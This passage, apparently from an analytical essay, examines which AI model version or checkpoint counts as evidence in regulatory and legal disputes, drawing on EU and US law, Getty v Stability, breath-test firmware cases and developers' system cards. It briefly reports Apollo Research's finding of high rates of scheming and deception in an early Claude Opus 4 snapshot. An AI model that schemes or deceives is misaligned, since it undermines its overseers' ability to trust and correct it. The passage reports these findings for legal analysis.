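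The version tested in February can still show what the firm knew and could have fixed. But if the firm kept training the model afterwards, that version is weak evidence of the design that reached users.

If a customer's fine-tuned copy caused the harm, an analyst should examine that copy first. The developer will say that the customer created the problem. The analyst can test that claim by running the same analysis on the developer's version and the customer's. If the flaw is in both, the customer's fine-tuning can't be its only cause.

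A false safety claim usually involves two versions of a model. Suppose the firm announced in February that its chatbot couldn't help with network attacks, and honest tests of the February checkpoint supported this. If the firm then added the adapter and left the announcement up, the claim was false of the model people were using. Testing the February checkpoint can show whether the firm had a basis for the claim, but testing whether users could rely on it requires the March model. If the firm had instead said "we tested this model before release", the dispute would be about whether the February and March versions were the same model.

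### How the EU treats modified models

The EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change, made after an AI system is on the market or in service, that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. This assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 25, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

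This test depends on the effects of a change, not its size. Quantising a system that screens job applicants could meet the test if it made the system too inaccurate to comply. A large monthly retraining might not meet it if the provider had planned and assessed the retraining in advance.

The Act is less clear about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It doesn't say who is responsible for compliance when someone fine-tunes another company's model, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission filled the gap with guidelines in July 2025. According to its *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third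 of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risks and a third of 10²³ for others.

Few adapters come near this threshold. Engineers estimate training compute as about six operations per weight per token. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. That much training could still teach the model a forbidden task. The threshold reasonably spares small companies burdensome duties, but it is a poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed.

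The threshold applies only to other companies. The original provider's later training, including fine-tuning after release, is always part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A firm therefore can't escape its duties by retraining its model and calling it new. But this also means two checkpoints can be the same model in law and give different results under a probe. The hypothetical firm could be right that its 16-bit file and the March chatbot were legally the same model, but its expert's report would still not show what the chatbot could do.

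The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, also from July 2025, distinguishes between versions of the same model. Companies that sign it agree to update their documentation when they release a new version, and to keep the old documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. The documentation form has an entry for evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a hash, where available. For models that pose systemic risks, the company's report to the Commission must describe the versions in use and how their risks and safeguards differ. A regulator could use these records to list the candidate versions, but they don't show which version answered a particular user.

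### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they decide when a modification is substantial. Smaller frontier developers must publish the reports but not the criterion. In a dispute with a large developer, the regulator would probably first ask whether the developer had followed its own criterion.

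Under the law, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. An internal version therefore needs no transparency report, but large developers must send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

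The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A frontier developer that relied on February tests would have a better defence if it made the statement before anyone had planned the adapter than if the adapter was already running.

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same wording on all these points, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state's law specifies which checkpoint an expert should examine in a dispute.

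### Getty Images v Stability AI

The fullest judicial discussion of AI model versions so far is in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty, which licenses photographs, sued over Stable Diffusion, a series of models that generate images from text. It claimed, among other things, that the models infringed its trade marks by sometimes producing pictures with distorted copies of the Getty Images or iStock watermark. Before considering infringement, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith asked, for each version, whether at least one real user in the UK had generated such a watermark.

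| Version | First released | Origin | Watermarks shown in real UK use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | Academic researchers, using computing power from Stability | Getty Images and iStock (1.2 to 1.4) |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | November and December 2022 | Trained from scratch, then trained further | Getty Images only |
| XL | April 2023 | A new series with higher resolution | None |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Based on the architecture of XL | None |

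The names were a poor guide to how the models were related. Version 1.6 came a year after version 2.0 and had more in common with XL than with 1.4.

Getty asked Smith to infer that XL and 1.6 must also produce watermarks, because the earlier versions did. Smith refused because nobody had found a watermark from either model in ordinary use, an expert thought the filtering of the training data had improved, and internal messages showed that Stability had worked on the problem before releasing XL. Getty did have one watermarked XL picture, of a "steampunk" musician, but Smith held that it couldn't be attributed to the released weights because Stability had made it while still developing XL. In Getty's experiments, XL produced one watermarked picture and 1.6 produced three, but Smith saw no evidence that real users wrote prompts like Getty's.

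The ruling allows some inferences from one version to another. Smith rejected this one because there was evidence of a relevant change between the versions. The inference would have been stronger without that evidence and with only a small update between the two versions. Smith also used a picture from version 1.5, which was no longer part of the case, as evidence that real users write "news photo" in their prompts. It didn't matter which version had made the picture, because it was evidence about the users.

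Liability also depended on how people had accessed the model. Stability was responsible for version 1.4 when people used it through the company's own services, but not when they downloaded it from the academic researchers' pages, even though the weights were the same. An expert who matched the hashes would still have needed to know how the user had accessed the model.

Better evidence about the later versions may have existed. Stability had more than 243 million images made by users of DreamStudio, its web service. Stability's lawyers said that the images would take 472 hours to transfer and would be very expensive to store, and Getty decided not to pursue them. Smith held that Getty couldn't complain afterwards about the missing evidence, since it had to prove its case for each version.

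In December 2025, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on a separate copyright claim but refused Stability permission to appeal the trade mark findings, according to Popple and Acton (2026). No ruling on the appeal is known.

### Breath-test firmware in New Jersey

The versions in *Getty* were the subject of the dispute, but those in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun* (2008) were versions of an instrument that produced evidence. Twenty people accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest, a machine that estimates blood alcohol from breath. It measures two breath samples in two ways each. If the four readings are too far apart, it prompts for a third sample.

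Version 3.8 of the machine's built-in software allowed a gap of 0.01 percentage points or 10% between the highest and lowest readings. A trial court then misdescribed the limit as 10% in either direction. The state had the manufacturer reprogram the machine to match that description, although Brettell, who had set the original limit, knew it was mathematically wrong. The new version, 3.11, accepted readings up to 10% above or below their average, which doubled the range.

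Suppose the readings are 0.138, 0.142, 0.158 and 0.162, with an average of 0.150. Version 3.11 accepts anything from 0.135 to 0.165, so the test is valid. Under version 3.8, the gap of 0.024 between the lowest and highest readings is well over the limit, and the driver has to give another sample. The court compared data from places using the two versions and found that readings outside the permitted range had almost disappeared under 3.11.

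The court found the machine generally reliable and, instead of rejecting all of 3.11's results, ordered the state to recheck those in pending cases. It set the limit at 5% or 0.005 percentage points on either side of the average, whichever was greater, and a result outside that limit could no longer prove the offence by itself. The state could recheck the results because each printout listed the separate readings as well as the final figure. A chatbot's log could allow the same kind of recheck if it recorded enough for an expert to correct a fault without rerunning the old version.

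The court also ordered changes to make later versions easier to identify. Every printout had to state the software version, only the manufacturer could alter the software, and the state had to explain each revision in detail, not just give notice that the software had changed. If AI services followed the same rules, each answer would come with a version identifier that users could save, and providers would have to describe updates more specifically than "various improvements".

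In an earlier order, the New Jersey Supreme Court limited source code testing to versions 3.8 and 3.11, and let the defendants drop 3.8 if none of the pending cases had used it. A similar limit makes sense for AI disputes, because a developer may have thousands of checkpoints, but only those connected to the disputed events or claims need expensive analysis.

Five years later, the state asked the New Jersey Supreme Court for permission to keep using 3.11, noting that the court had evaluated that version. Defendants objected that the state had never made the revisions. The court rejected their challenge and again found the test reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). An appellate opinion published by New Jersey Courts shows 3.11 still in use in a case with calibration certificates from August 2015. The state's request illustrates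 a difficulty with updates, which is that a corrected version may be better but nobody has examined it yet.

In *Pickett*, the DNA-software case, the prosecution had the opposite problem, because its studies covered only older versions of the software. The court postponed deciding whether the software was reliable.

### Models tested before release

When Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The announcement, quoted by Willison in *llama 4*, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one developers could download.

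LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to Willison (2025). LMArena published over 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its policies. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd, according to a post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

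Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers did with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which reports the reply, calls it somewhat evasive. The article also notes that LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model "Experimental".

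Both sides have a point. The score was real, and checking it would require the experimental version. But most readers would have taken the score as a guide to the model they could download, and only a test of that model could show how misleading the score was. If the dispute had reached a court, an expert would have needed both sets of weights.

Developers sometimes disclose a similar gap in their own safety reports. According to OpenAI's system card for o1 (December 2024), which reports the model's safety tests, outside testers and the company's dangerous-capability tests used a "near-final" checkpoint, while some other tests used the released one. OpenAI said the training in between had made small improvements in following instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgment may well be right for a broad capability, but it is less reliable for a probe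 with a fixed threshold, since Shire and Kim saw the detection rate halve between two neighbouring releases of Mistral's chat model.

Sometimes the earlier version gives the worse result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) reports that the outside group Apollo Research tested an early snapshot, found high rates of scheming and deception, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and said it had largely fixed the underlying problem before release. An accuser who cited Apollo's result against the released model would face the same difficulty as Getty with the steampunk musician. But the result would be good evidence of what Anthropic knew, and a reason to ask for the same tests on the final version.

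A developer can prevent much of this confusion by printing the hash of the tested weights beside each behavioural or interpretability result.

### Services that run several versions at once

A service may have no single "March version". Companies test updates on some users, send easy questions to smaller models, and switch users to a cheaper model when they reach a usage limit. One name can also cover a model with safeguards and the same model without them. The *Getty* judgment quotes a warning that Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, gave two weeks before Stable Diffusion's public release. Passos wrote that if someone made "horrible things" with the open model and posted them as Stable Diffusion, the filtered service of the same name might get the blame.

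Suppose the hypothetical firm sent 80% of March requests to variant A and 20% to variant B. When users asked for help with an attack, A gave it 0.1% of the time and B 2% of the time. If such requests reached both variants in proportion to their traffic, then out of 100,000 of them, A would have helped with 80 and B with 400. If the log for a forbidden answer didn't record the variant, there would be an 83% chance that the answer came from B, although B handled only a fifth of the traffic.

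An expert who has both variants and the complete input can do better by calculating how probable each makes the exact words of the answer. Suppose B makes them 2% more probable per token on average. Over 300 tokens, this compounds to 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380 to 1 in favour of B. Before looking at the words, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of A because it handled more of the traffic. Combining the two gives about 95 to 1 in favour of B. The calculation assumes that the expert knows the settings the firm used and that no third variant was running.

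Which variants the regulator needs depends on the accusation. If it concerns one harmful answer, the regulator needs the variant that generated it. If it concerns how often the service broke the rule, the regulator needs every variant and its share of the traffic. If the firm is accused of breaking a ban on offering a capability to the public, one variant with that capability is enough to show a violation, and the firm can't defend itself by presenting another variant that lacks it.

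### Choosing a substitute

If the relevant checkpoint is gone, a court may penalise the party that lost it, but may also have to decide whether to use another version instead. The closest version by date may not be the closest in content. The firm's April model may be only a few weeks newer than the March one, but if the firm removed the adapter and added refusal training, a February checkpoint with the original adapter would be a much better substitute. Release notes and training records can show how many steps separate two versions, and tests of descent can check whether they are related.

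An expert can also compare candidates on the disputed conversations, as with two variants. The version that gives the March answers the highest probability is the closest match on that evidence, but the right checkpoint may not be among the candidates. The expert should therefore check how much probability a model normally gives its own answers, and reject any candidate that gives the March answers far less.

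An investigator can also examine the releases just before and after the missing one. If both have the disputed property, the missing version probably did too. If neither does, that is weaker evidence that the missing version lacked it, because a property can appear in one release and disappear in the next. For example, an investigator who had only the versions of GPT-4o before and after the flattering one would have missed the problem.

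The party that lost the checkpoint shouldn't choose the substitute alone, because it has an incentive to pick the version that most helps its case, and the accuser has the opposite incentive. The two sides could agree on a short list of versions and have the expert report the results for all of them. The expert should also state which way each known difference from the lost checkpoint is likely to push the result. For example, a missing adapter mainly weakens a finding of no problem.

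### The relevant checkpoint in the hypothetical case

The regulator accuses the firm of giving users forbidden help in March, so the relevant version is the 4-bit model with the adapter and instructions that produced the conversations in question. If the firm was running several variants, the regulator has to identify the one behind each conversation.

The firm's best argument for its 16-bit file is that the March model was made from it and that the law may treat the two as one model. But *Getty* suggests that a court will look for evidence of what changed between versions, and the firm had added an adapter. To extend its expert's finding to the March chatbot, the firm would need evidence that the adapter made no difference, and it no longer has the adapter.

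The firm might say a business customer trained the adapter. The customer's copy would then be the relevant version, and the firm would still have served it. Whether the firm, the customer or both are responsible depends on how the red line is written. The EU's compute threshold wouldn't settle this, because it only determines who has a provider's duties under the AI Act.

The 16-bit file would become directly relevant if the regulator also accused the firm of publishing a safety claim in February that its tests of that checkpoint didn't support. The regulator could examine the file to check this, but would need a hash from February to show that the firm hadn't retrained the checkpoint since.

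The regulator can avoid much of the argument by defining the model in its first letter. A request about "your chatbot" is too vague. A better request would cover every deployed model that produced the listed conversations and the versions tested before release. People who draft red lines can help by stating whether a prohibition covers only the versions users can reach or every version a developer makes.
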